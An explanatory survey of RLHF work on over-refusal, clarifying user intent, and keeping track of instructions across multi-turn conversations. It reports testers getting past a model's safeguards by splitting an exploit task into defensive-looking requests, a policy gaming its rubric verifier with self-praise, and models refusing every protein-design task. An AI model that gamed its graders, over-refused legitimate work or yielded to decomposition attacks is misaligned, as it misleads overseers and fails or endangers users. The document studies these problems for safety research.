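Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found little sign that four open reasoning models examine both the harmful and the innocent reading of an alarming request before they reply. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the models' reasoning mostly stayed harmless, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to as well. Kim and Kumar argue that a model has to think through the harmful reading to tell it from the innocent one, and that otherwise its reasoning only confirms a decision already made.

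They therefore trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, with two rewards that pull in opposite directions. If M is the harmfulness score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives a text, the rewards on harmful prompts are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M(\text{reasoning}),\ 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(\text{answer})$$

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive for extreme reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for helpfulness instead.

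Adding the two rewards and giving every token the total soon made the answers safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. In the version that worked, Kim and Kumar calculated one GRPO advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens, so each part was credited only with its own reward.

Each model's score combines how often it resisted automated attacks with how often it answered harmless prompts that look dangerous, including those in XSTest. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930. Training with the summed reward gave 0.910, and rewarding only safe answers on harmful prompts gave 0.892. An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

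These differences are modest, and the score is a quadratic mean, which favours models with uneven rates, so rates of 1.0 and 0.8 beat two rates of 0.9. In another test, the researchers began the model's reasoning with several harmful sentences and let it continue. SEAR-1.5B's answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety, but the moderation tool that scored them had also supplied the training reward. A developer who used this method would also have to hide the harmful reasoning from users.

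### Asking what the request is for

A model can also ask about the user's purpose before deciding whether to help. As with any clarifying question, this is worthwhile only if some answer would change the reply.

In the router example with a penalty of 10, full help earns an average reward of 0.45 and partial help earns 0.52. The model could instead ask whose router it is, give full instructions to everyone who claims to own it and refuse the rest. If half the intruders lie and the others admit the truth or give up, the average reward rises to 0.70, minus a deduction for the time and annoyance the question causes. If every intruder lies, the average stays at 0.45, and giving everyone partial help without asking would have been better.

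A user's admission of a harmful purpose is stronger evidence than a claim of a good one, because users gain nothing by falsely admitting to harm, while anyone can easily claim to mean well. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In tests on violent extremism, it was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

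When a model asks also matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, sometimes by asking a question. Reviewers found that in long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

A model can sometimes avoid relying on a user's word by offering help that works only if the user's claim is true. If a user says a router is theirs, for example, the model can explain how to hold down the reset button, which someone next door couldn't reach.

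When no such answer exists, a developer can check the user outside the conversation. Anthropic offers vetted people and organisations the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to draw a stricter line for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. In the payoff example, if vetting reduced the share of harmful users from 5% to 0.1%, full help would beat refusal for penalties up to 999, instead of up to 19.

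### When should a model refuse firmly?

Partial answers can give too much detail, a risk that a firm refusal avoids. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on harmful requests, and most of the gap involved illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and many of these replies discouraged drug use, so a public health worker might have judged some of them acceptable. Anthropic had a similar concern about Opus 5, whose replies in harm-reduction contexts were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

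Judging each reply on its own also misses harm that builds up over several replies. Anthropic hired testers who spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known software exploits. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal, but in ten sessions the testers got useful pieces by splitting the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, although a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. A developer could prevent this only by refusing much of the legitimate work that the pieces resemble.

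OpenAI still relies on firm refusals in cybersecurity, where Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the payoff table, where refusing scores higher than even partial help if the penalty is high enough.

Unnecessary refusals harm people with legitimate purposes, and the harm grows when a model is one component of a longer process. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline stops the whole pipeline. In an earlier experiment they cite, three of six leading models refused every task.

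A refusal also prevents less harm if another model will answer. On the RefusalBench prompts, one provider refused nearly every request and another provider's model refused one in a thousand, so a user turned away by the first could have gone to the second. This argument is weaker for the most dangerous requests, because only the strongest models can help much with them, which makes a refusal from one harder to get around.

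## How does a model learn to follow instructions given turns earlier?

A model can also fail a user by dropping an instruction from earlier in the conversation. Suppose a user begins with "Answer in French, in under 50 words" and asks how to bake bread. In turn 4 the user writes "English from now on, please", and in turn 10 asks which flour to buy. The tenth reply should be in English and still under 50 words.

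To reply correctly, the model has to keep applying the word limit, although nobody has repeated it, and change only the language in response to turn 4. If it replied in French, it would be following an instruction the user has withdrawn, and if it wrote 200 words in English, it would be dropping the word limit along with the French. The model also has to judge how many replies a change applies to, because "Say that again in English" probably applies to one reply and "English from now on" to all later ones.

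The right answer also depends on who else has given instructions. If the chatbot is part of an app for practising French, the developer's system message may require every reply to be in French. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the user can't override that, so the model should keep replying in French and say that it can't switch. The user can still set the word limit.

### What a reward for one reply can teach

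Rewarding single replies can teach all of this, because the reward model receives the earlier turns as input along with the latest reply. Meta built the reward models for its open chat models this way, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Suppose the policy samples eight replies to the question about flour, and three of them are too long or in French. If the reward model scores those three lower, training makes them less likely, and the policy learns to base its reply on text from several turns back. A broken word limit is visible in the reply itself, unlike the benefit of a clarifying question.

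Training requires conversations long enough for an early instruction to matter, and these are scarce. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons from dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns. The two Anthropic datasets it added averaged 3.0 turns, and the other five public datasets had only single-turn examples. Few of these comparisons could have tested whether a model still followed an instruction after ten turns.

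Labellers also have to notice when a reply breaks an earlier instruction. Suppose a user sets a 50-word limit in turn 1, and labellers compare two replies in turn 12, one that keeps to the limit and a more informative one of 180 words. Labellers who remember the limit pick the short reply 95% of the time, and those who have overlooked it do so 30% of the time. The short reply wins a majority only if at least 31% of labellers remember. If 20% do, it wins 43% of comparisons. By the formula given earlier, with β at 0.1, a model that initially kept to the limit half the time would end up doing so about 6% of the time. The reward model still receives the instruction as input, but it has learned from the labels to disregard an instruction given eleven turns earlier.

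AI judges often pass replies that human raters fail. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gave language models whole conversations and asked them to judge the final replies using pass/fail criteria. The judges agreed with human raters only about 37% of the time. The human raters failed about 77% of the replies, so failing every reply would have produced more agreement, and the judges must have passed more than half of the replies that people failed. Agreement rose to 94% when a person wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation and the judge saw only that question and the final reply. In one conversation, a user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. The judge is asked only whether any of the recipes contains nuts.

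People can keep track of instructions when they are careful. Those who wrote reference answers for *MMMT-IF* (2024), a benchmark of chats that include images, followed 94% of the instructions given during a chat. But a labeller choosing between two finished replies has less reason to reread the first turn than someone writing answers for a test of instruction following.

### Ghost Attention

Meta's first RLHF models for Llama 2 tended to stop following an initial instruction after a few turns, even though the reward model's input included it. To address this, Meta used a method called Ghost Attention, which changed the fine-tuning data but not the reward. The method builds each example in four steps.

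1. Take an existing conversation of several turns and choose an instruction that should hold throughout, such as "answer in French".
2. Attach the instruction to every user message and have the latest RLHF model write the next reply. The model has just received a reminder, so it answers in French.
3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first, and keep the French reply.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, but count only that last reply in the training loss.

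The fourth step matters because the older assistant messages in the conversation may be in English, and learning to produce them would teach the model to ignore the instruction. Instead, the model learns to write the reply it would have written after a fresh reminder, even though the instruction appears only once, earlier in the conversation. Meta used instructions about hobbies, languages and public figures, sometimes combining several. Half the time it shortened them, for example from "Act as Napoleon from now on" to "Figure: Napoleon".

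Meta tested the method by giving the model a persona or hobby in the first message and asking about it later. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Turn | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The improvement is very large, but the test was easy. Questions such as "What is your name?" test whether the model can recall an instruction, not whether it acts on it unprompted, and Meta had trained the model on personas and hobbies. The skill showed some signs of carrying over to new instructions, since the model also kept answering in haiku when told to, an instruction that was not in the training data.

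Ghost Attention did not cover conversations in which the instruction changes partway through. *Llama 2* suggests adding them, and the same method would work. A trainer could attach "answer in French" to the first three user messages and "answer in English" to the rest, collect the reply, and then delete all but the first copy of each instruction.

An instruction changed partway through a conversation, such as in turn 4 of ten, may need this help more than an opening instruction does, because models tend to neglect the middle turns. In one experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a user supplied new documents in every turn and asked for an updated summary with citations. By turn 8, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from turns 2 and 3.

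### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

A model needs instruction-hierarchy training to handle conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, Lambert notes that OpenAI and other providers place further instructions above the system message, which users may never see. The chat template's role labels mark each message's source but don't rank the sources, so the model has to learn the ranking from examples.

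Some training examples should contain compatible instructions from different sources. A trainer can split the request "Explain sourdough in French, in under 50 words" by putting the instruction to use French in the system message and the word limit in the user's message. The reply to the original request then serves as the target response. This teaches the model to combine instructions from several places.

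In other examples, the sources of instructions conflict. For instance, the system message requires French but the user asks for English. The preferred reply is in French, with a short note that the app can't switch languages, and the rejected reply is in English. A labeller who saw only the user's last message would prefer the English reply, so labellers need to read the system message and know that it takes priority over the user's request.

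A third kind of example keeps the model from following the system message too rigidly. If the system message says only that French is the default and the user asks for English, the preferred reply is in English, because the user is entitled to change a default. Without such examples, a model could get a high reward by ignoring every request that conflicts with the system message, much as a model trained only on harmful requests learns to over-refuse.

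### Checking each instruction separately

A program can check whether a reply meets a word limit or is in the right language. It checks every instruction that somebody has put on its list, including those from earlier turns. For the bread conversation, the list is "French, under 50 words" for the first three turns and "English, under 50 words" from the fourth. A trainer can give a reply a reward of 1 if it passes every check on the current list and 0 otherwise.

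Such a reward is accurate but narrow. "Buy strong flour" passes both checks but may not be much help, so a trainer also needs some measure of quality. A model may also learn the particular constraints it trains on without getting better at following instructions in general. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ComplexIF* that IFBench, a benchmark with 58 types of checkable constraint, measures this by using separate constraints for training and testing.

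Many instructions, such as keeping a friendly tone or replacing two sections of an earlier answer, can't be checked by a program. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics for these. In one example, a user has been planning hikes in the Ozarks over several turns. A judge uses the rubric to check whether the final reply lists five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, gives times in a set format, and replaces two named trails from the previous turn. The last item tests whether the model made a requested change to its earlier answer, and the judge can check this without working out what the whole conversation requires.

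Writing rubrics by hand for every training prompt would cost too much, so the researchers, most of them at Meta, trained two helper models from Llama 4 Maverick. The first writes the rubrics. Training on several thousand expert-written rubrics raised its F1 score for matching the experts' criteria from 0.64 to 0.79. The second, the verifier, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. The researchers trained it first to imitate expert verdicts and then with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of criteria on which its verdict matched the expert's. Its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as that of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

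He et al. then trained the policy, also Llama 4 Maverick, with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. The policy soon learned to cheat by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which sometimes led the verifier to mark unmet criteria as met. They added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring the reply to be free of such self-praise and the other requiring it to be complete, and report that this solved the problem.

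| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in one message | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Instructions in the system message | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |

The first three rows come from the researchers' own benchmark and give the percentage of replies that met every criterion. The score for system messages rose the most. MultiChallenge is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because other people wrote its items, but the 2.9-point difference is only about eight of 273 conversations and could be chance.

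With an all-or-nothing reward, a method like GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies that all fail. If a model meets every criterion 12.5% of the time, this happens in about a third of groups of eight. Partial credit avoids the problem, but the model loses little by ignoring an awkward instruction, since a reply that meets six of seven criteria still earns 0.86.

He and colleagues compared all-or-nothing reward, partial credit and a mixture of the two. All-or-nothing reward had the best average score, 58.1, followed by the mixture at 55.7 and partial credit at 53.6. The breakdown of these figures seems to contain mistakes. The mixture's three category scores average 52.8, not 55.7. The model trained with partial credit appears to do worse on single messages than it did before training, yet it scores eight points higher than the all-or-nothing model on instructions from earlier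 turns. Two numbers may have been swapped. The overall ranking is plausible, but we can't tell from this comparison which reward is better for instructions from earlier turns.

### Conversations that go wrong gradually

Rubrics and programs judge the final reply. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reward model better at judging whole conversations. They point out that most preference datasets contain single-turn pairs, or longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on such data never compares two conversations in which one assistant did slightly worse throughout.

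The method creates such pairs without human labels. It takes a conversation from Skywork, a public preference dataset, cuts it off at a random turn, and makes two copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro then continues both copies for up to five turns, playing both the user and the assistant. In the first copy, the assistant answers the user's actual request. In the second, Gemini changes the user's latest message into a related but different request and answers that request well.

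For example, if the user asks which flour to buy, the assistant might privately change the question to which flour keeps longest. The transcript leaves out the altered question, so it shows a fluent answer to something the user didn't ask. The simulated user continues from there, and the assistant does the same in the next turn. The first conversation is then labeled as preferred and the second as rejected.

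The researchers trained two reward models from Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained one on about 73,000 Skywork pairs and the other on the same pairs plus 31,000 new ones. Each reward model then chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies from a chat model at every turn of three-turn conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations guided by the second reward model, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, the second reward model's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 85.7% for the first, mostly because it did better on reasoning questions. Its score for ordinary chat was slightly lower, at 91.6% compared with 91.9%.

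These results are encouraging but don't establish what caused the improvement. Gemini wrote the new pairs, played the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the second reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. The comparison also lacks a control with 31,000 extra pairs that differ only in the last turn, which would show whether the improvement came from spreading the difference over several turns.

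The method is also less suited to old instructions than it first appears, because the assistant alters only the latest request. The rejected conversations therefore mainly show answers to the wrong question. A reply that answers the right question in 180 words, ignoring a limit from turn 1, would appear only by accident. A trainer could fix this by having the assistant alter or drop an instruction from an earlier turn. Li and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a chat model, though a model that scores conversations could in principle supply a reward for a whole conversation.

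### How well do models keep to earlier instructions?

Two benchmarks became the usual tests of this skill. The first, from some of the same Meta researchers who later worked on rubrics, starts with a request that carries one or more checkable instructions and adds another in each of two further turns. In an example from He, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IF*, the user wants an advertisement for a divorce lawyer, and later turns add constraints such as a word limit or a required phrase. A program checks every instruction given so far. The benchmark has 4,501 conversations in eight languages, and these were some of the scores at launch:

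| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.877 | 0.783 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.707 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.817 | 0.705 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.631 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.758 | 0.624 | 0.540 |

Every model's score falls, but forgetting explains only part of the drop. The score is the average of the share of instructions followed and the share of conversations in which the model has followed every instruction so far. The second share falls as instructions accumulate, even if the model forgets none of them. If each turn added one instruction and a model followed each of them 90% of the time, its score would fall from 0.90 to about 0.81 by turn 3, which is half the drop that o1-preview showed.

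The researchers therefore also counted how often a model broke an instruction it had followed in the previous turn. All the models did this, but the stronger ones did it less often. The two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were best at correcting earlier failures, fixing about a quarter of them in a later turn.

Public listings show little improvement in scores since then. The highest score on the site LLM Stats is 0.806, for a Qwen reasoning model from July 2025. o1-preview averaged 0.789 over the three turns at launch, which is comparable if the Qwen score is also a three-turn average.

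Multi-IF never tests amendments, because it excludes conversations in which two instructions conflict, but MultiChallenge does. Its 273 conversations run to at most ten turns, and 69 of them test whether a model keeps to an instruction from the first turn. In one, a user is planning a children's film festival and says never to suggest films with a UK rating of 15 or 18. The final message asks for historical films about different cultures and doesn't mention ratings. Another 41 test editing. A user changes a schedule several times, then asks for a change to the plan as it stood before one of those edits.

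| Model at launch | First-turn instructions kept | Right version edited | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 24.4% | 41.4% |
| o1-preview | 34.3% | 39.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.4% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 17.1% | 12.5% |

The scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed. The differences between columns are more informative. Claude was much better at keeping an instruction than at tracking changes, while o1-preview was slightly better at tracking changes, so a model's skill at one doesn't always match its skill at the other.

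The newest results are from *ComplexIF*, published in November 2026, in which Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations of up to ten turns. The models did not include the strongest available by then. On tasks with one to three constraints that a program can check, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint 48.4% of the time, and the average model did so 25.1% of the time. These constraints are precise, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. On a second set of tasks, with instructions about things like tone and audience, scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the design gave it some advantage, because the set includes only tasks it had solved at least once in eight attempts and it was one of the three judges.

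Forgetting played little part in these failures. Models met a constraint from the opening message as often as one from the final message, and conversations of ten turns were no harder than conversations of four. What hurt was having several constraints at once:

| Constraints in force | Tasks on which the model met all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% |

Thinking before answering raised the score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, a larger gain than going from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one. Replies also took several times longer to generate. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them, which would help with old and new instructions alike.

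In all of these tasks, a constraint stays in force once the user has stated it, so *ComplexIF* doesn't test how models respond when users change their minds. The EvolIF benchmark changes topics and constraints during the conversation and stops when the model fails several turns in a row. GPT-5 had the best result on EvolIF, a stability score of 66.4%, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026).

Ten turns is also not very long. In SEQUOR, which Xu and colleagues cite, accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns, most of all when the user kept adding constraints. Leading models scored below 60% on MedMT-Bench, a set of medical conversations averaging 22 rounds, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). *ComplexIF* also makes persistence easier than in real use, because a strong model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. In an ordinary chat, a model continues from its own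 replies, so if it slipped into 200-word answers in turn 5, its input still includes them in turn 10.

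## Why do models lose track over many turns, and what reward helps?

An instruction such as a word limit is complete when the user gives it, but users often describe the task itself over several messages. For example, a user might ask for a speech, mention two messages later that it is for a colleague's retirement, and later add that the colleague hates fuss. The model has to combine these details into one speech and drop whatever it assumed before it had them.

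### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, published in May 2025, measured how much worse models do in this situation. The researchers split about 600 tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation, so it can answer a question if the model asks one. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the pieces run out.

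The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task. Every model did worse on every type of task when the information came in pieces than when it came in a single message, and scores fell by an average of 39%. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
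| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

Splitting a task also rewords it, which could have made it harder. But when models got all the pieces at once in a bulleted list, scores stayed at 95% of the original level. The number of pieces mattered little, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lost track even when the task was split in two. They had no trouble translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones. In the other tasks, a new piece can change the whole answer.

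The researchers attribute most of the drop to lost reliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across repeated runs of a task, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. These measures are harder to interpret on tasks where answers are only right or wrong. A model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so almost any moderate fall in its success rate shows up as unreliability. But the figures do show that the models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time.

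Making the model less random hardly helped when the information came in pieces. At the lowest temperature setting, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, GPT-4o's unreliability was still around 30 points, compared with 2.8 on complete requests. The remaining randomness matters because one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How an early answer anchors later ones

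In four of the six task types, models usually attempted a full answer in their first reply, when they had the least information. The timing varied more in code and maths. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

Suppose the model assumes that Jay needs 50 snowballs and works out how long making them will take. The user later says 60, but the working for 50 is still in the model's input, and the easiest continuation is to patch it. If the model also assumed that nothing melts, that assumption may survive the patch. The researchers saw signs of this patching in the length of the answers. Even fully correct programs were 27% longer when the model wrote them over several turns than when the request came in one message.

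The link between early answers and low scores is a correlation, and part of it may be an artefact. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured progress against the number of turns the conversation took, a correct first attempt would always fall on the last turn and count as late.

Still, the result adds to the case against guessing, which single-turn labels tend to favour. A wrong guess can spoil the later replies as well as the first.

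### Do newer models still get lost?

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on code, database, tool and maths tasks, with the pieces of each request given in a logical order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1 when it received the whole request at once and 48.5 when the request came in pieces. DeepSeek V3.2, which reasons before it answers, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

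Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The drop in performance varied with both the model and the task, and the models that did best on complete requests weren't necessarily the most robust. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), most of the tested systems that look up documents before answering also became less accurate over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the problem isn't inevitable. The first two studies did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

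### Do models misread the user or stick to their own replies?

Liu and colleagues argue that the model fails to work out what the user means. RLHF rewards helpful attempts and penalises evasive ones, so a model fills any gap with what a typical user would want. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the attempt, the model takes the silence as approval. The researchers split the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

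$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I} P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

Here I is what the user might intend. P(R | I) measures how well the model carries out a known intention, and P(I | C) measures how well it infers the intention from the conversation. On this account, only the inference fails, and larger models or better training can't fix it because the user has left out necessary information.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that models lose track because they stick to their own earlier replies. In their example, a user in a hurry has received a plan to take a taxi and then reduces the budget. The model keeps the plan and suggests finding people to share the ride, which takes time the user doesn't have. The researchers had GPT-4o compare each final reply with the one before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so whether the conversation ended well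 or badly. GPT-4o also traced 70–90% of wrong final answers to earlier replies and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn. These results rely on one model's reading of the transcripts, and a flaw in an earlier reply didn't necessarily cause the later one.

The original 2025 experiments already count against the strong version of Liu and colleagues' argument. By the last turn the user has supplied every piece of the request, and models do well when they see the same pieces as a list. In another experiment, the user ended the conversation by restating every piece, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the list with no conversation before it. The request was equally clear in both cases, so the remaining 14 points must come from the earlier conversation. Restating the request recovered more than half of the loss, although some of that gain may come from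 the extra attempt.

Liu and colleagues support their view with a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it to a fresh assistant. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6. But the mediator is told to ignore the AI's replies, and the fresh assistant never sees them, so the method removes inertia along with any ambiguity. Their results make simple forgetting an unlikely explanation, because a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

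The best test so far of whether a model's earlier replies make it lose track is to remove them and change nothing else. Li and colleagues took 2,973 conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. About a third of the conversations had clearly gone worse than the single-message version, so if bad earlier replies were the main cause, removing them should have helped much more. However, the 0.027 is a net effect, because removing the replies also removed useful work and left some user messages responding to text that was no longer there.

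The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, though most replacements made no difference. The model also rewrote everything after each replacement, so with about six replacements per conversation, some would have helped by chance. In a check with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply helped more than replaying the conversation unedited.

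Inertia therefore seems real, but mostly confined to a few damaging replies. It can't be the whole explanation, because models still seem to struggle when every assistant reply between the user's messages is just "Acknowledged". Combining details scattered over several turns may be hard in itself.

### Learning from the model's own single-turn answers

A model that fails at a task spread over several messages can often solve the same task when it is given in one message. Two training methods use the model's better single-message performance to correct its multi-turn performance.

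Chen and colleagues collect conversations in which the model is less likely to succeed than it would be with the complete request. They then use GRPO to train only the final reply, with the reward

$$R = R_v + \alpha R_s, \qquad R_s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{full}},\,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/n}$$

R_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. R_s, the "single-turn anchor", is the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model would assign to the reply's tokens if it had received the complete request x_full in one message. A reply that carries over an invented number would be improbable under a model that had seen only the real ones, so it scores low. The weight α is one divided by the number of sampled replies, so correctness still counts for much more.

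The researchers trained only on maths. "With corrections" in the table means the user first gave wrong figures and then corrected them, a case where waiting or asking a question would not have helped.

| Model and test | Before training | Reward for correctness only | With the anchor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths in pieces | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with corrections | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
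| Qwen3-4B, code in pieces | 37.0% | 47.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths in pieces | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths with corrections | 66.9% | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code in pieces | 31.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% |

Much of the gain came from training on conversations that had gone wrong, with an ordinary reward for correctness. Adding the anchor usually improved results further. The anchor also worked about as well without the correctness reward, so it could be useful for tasks where no program can check the answer. After training, the models still built on good earlier replies but copied less from bad ones.

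*FOUND IN CONVERSATION* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a two-stage form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from output it produced under better conditions.

1. Fine-tune the model on conversations in which it holds back while information is missing, asks for specific details when it can tell what they are, and answers once it has everything. The final answers are its own correct answers to the complete request.
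2. Let the model hold a conversation in its own words. At the last turn, compare its probabilities for each token of an answer with those of the original model, which sees all the pieces as a single list. Train the first set of probabilities to match the second.

The second stage gives the model feedback on every token, whereas an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole reply. It also doesn't need a stronger teacher. The table shows accuracy on maths problems.

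| Model | Single list, before training | In pieces, before | In pieces, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

The trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-turn performance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% with ready-made earlier replies and to 71.7% with the model's own replies. Much of the improvement thus depended on training the model in conversations it had helped write, which ordinary RLHF datasets don't provide. The smallest model also improved, but its score on the single list fell by 7.6 points.

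These results weaken the claim that training can't close the gap, at least for maths problems and models of this size. However, the user in these tests always supplied the next piece, and it's easy to tell whether a maths problem is complete. Someone who asks for a speech may have nothing more to add, and a model that has learned to wait for more details could irritate them.

Both methods apply reinforcement or distillation only to the last reply, so neither needs a reward for the whole conversation. The model learns from conversations long and messy enough to make it lose track, at a point where the right answer no longer depends on what the user says next. This can teach a model to recover from a bad early reply, but not which early reply would have been best. Chen, Wu and Leskovec used imitation to teach models how to choose early replies.

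### Rewarding the whole conversation

The obvious way to reward a good early reply is to count what follows from it. A whole-conversation reward replaces the single-turn reward r(x, y) with the return, which is a sum over the remaining turns:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(x_k,y_k), \qquad x_{k+1}=(x_k,\,y_k,\,u_{k+1})$$

Here u is the user's next message, which depends on the model's reply. The discount γ sets the weight given to later turns. With γ at 0, only the next reply matters, as in single-turn training.

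Suppose a clarifying question about the Saturday speech gets a reward of 0.3 and leads to a speech that gets 1.0. A guess gets 0.7 because it looks complete, but it is often wrong, so the next reply gets only 0.5 on average. Single-turn training therefore favors the guess. Over both turns, with the discount factor γ at 1, the question totals 1.3 and the guess 1.2. The question scores higher whenever γ is above 0.8.

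If the reward is the sum of the scores for each reply, and every reply scores above zero, longer conversations get more reward. A policy could then raise its reward by dragging the conversation out. Developers can instead score the whole conversation once at the end, average the reply scores, or penalize length.

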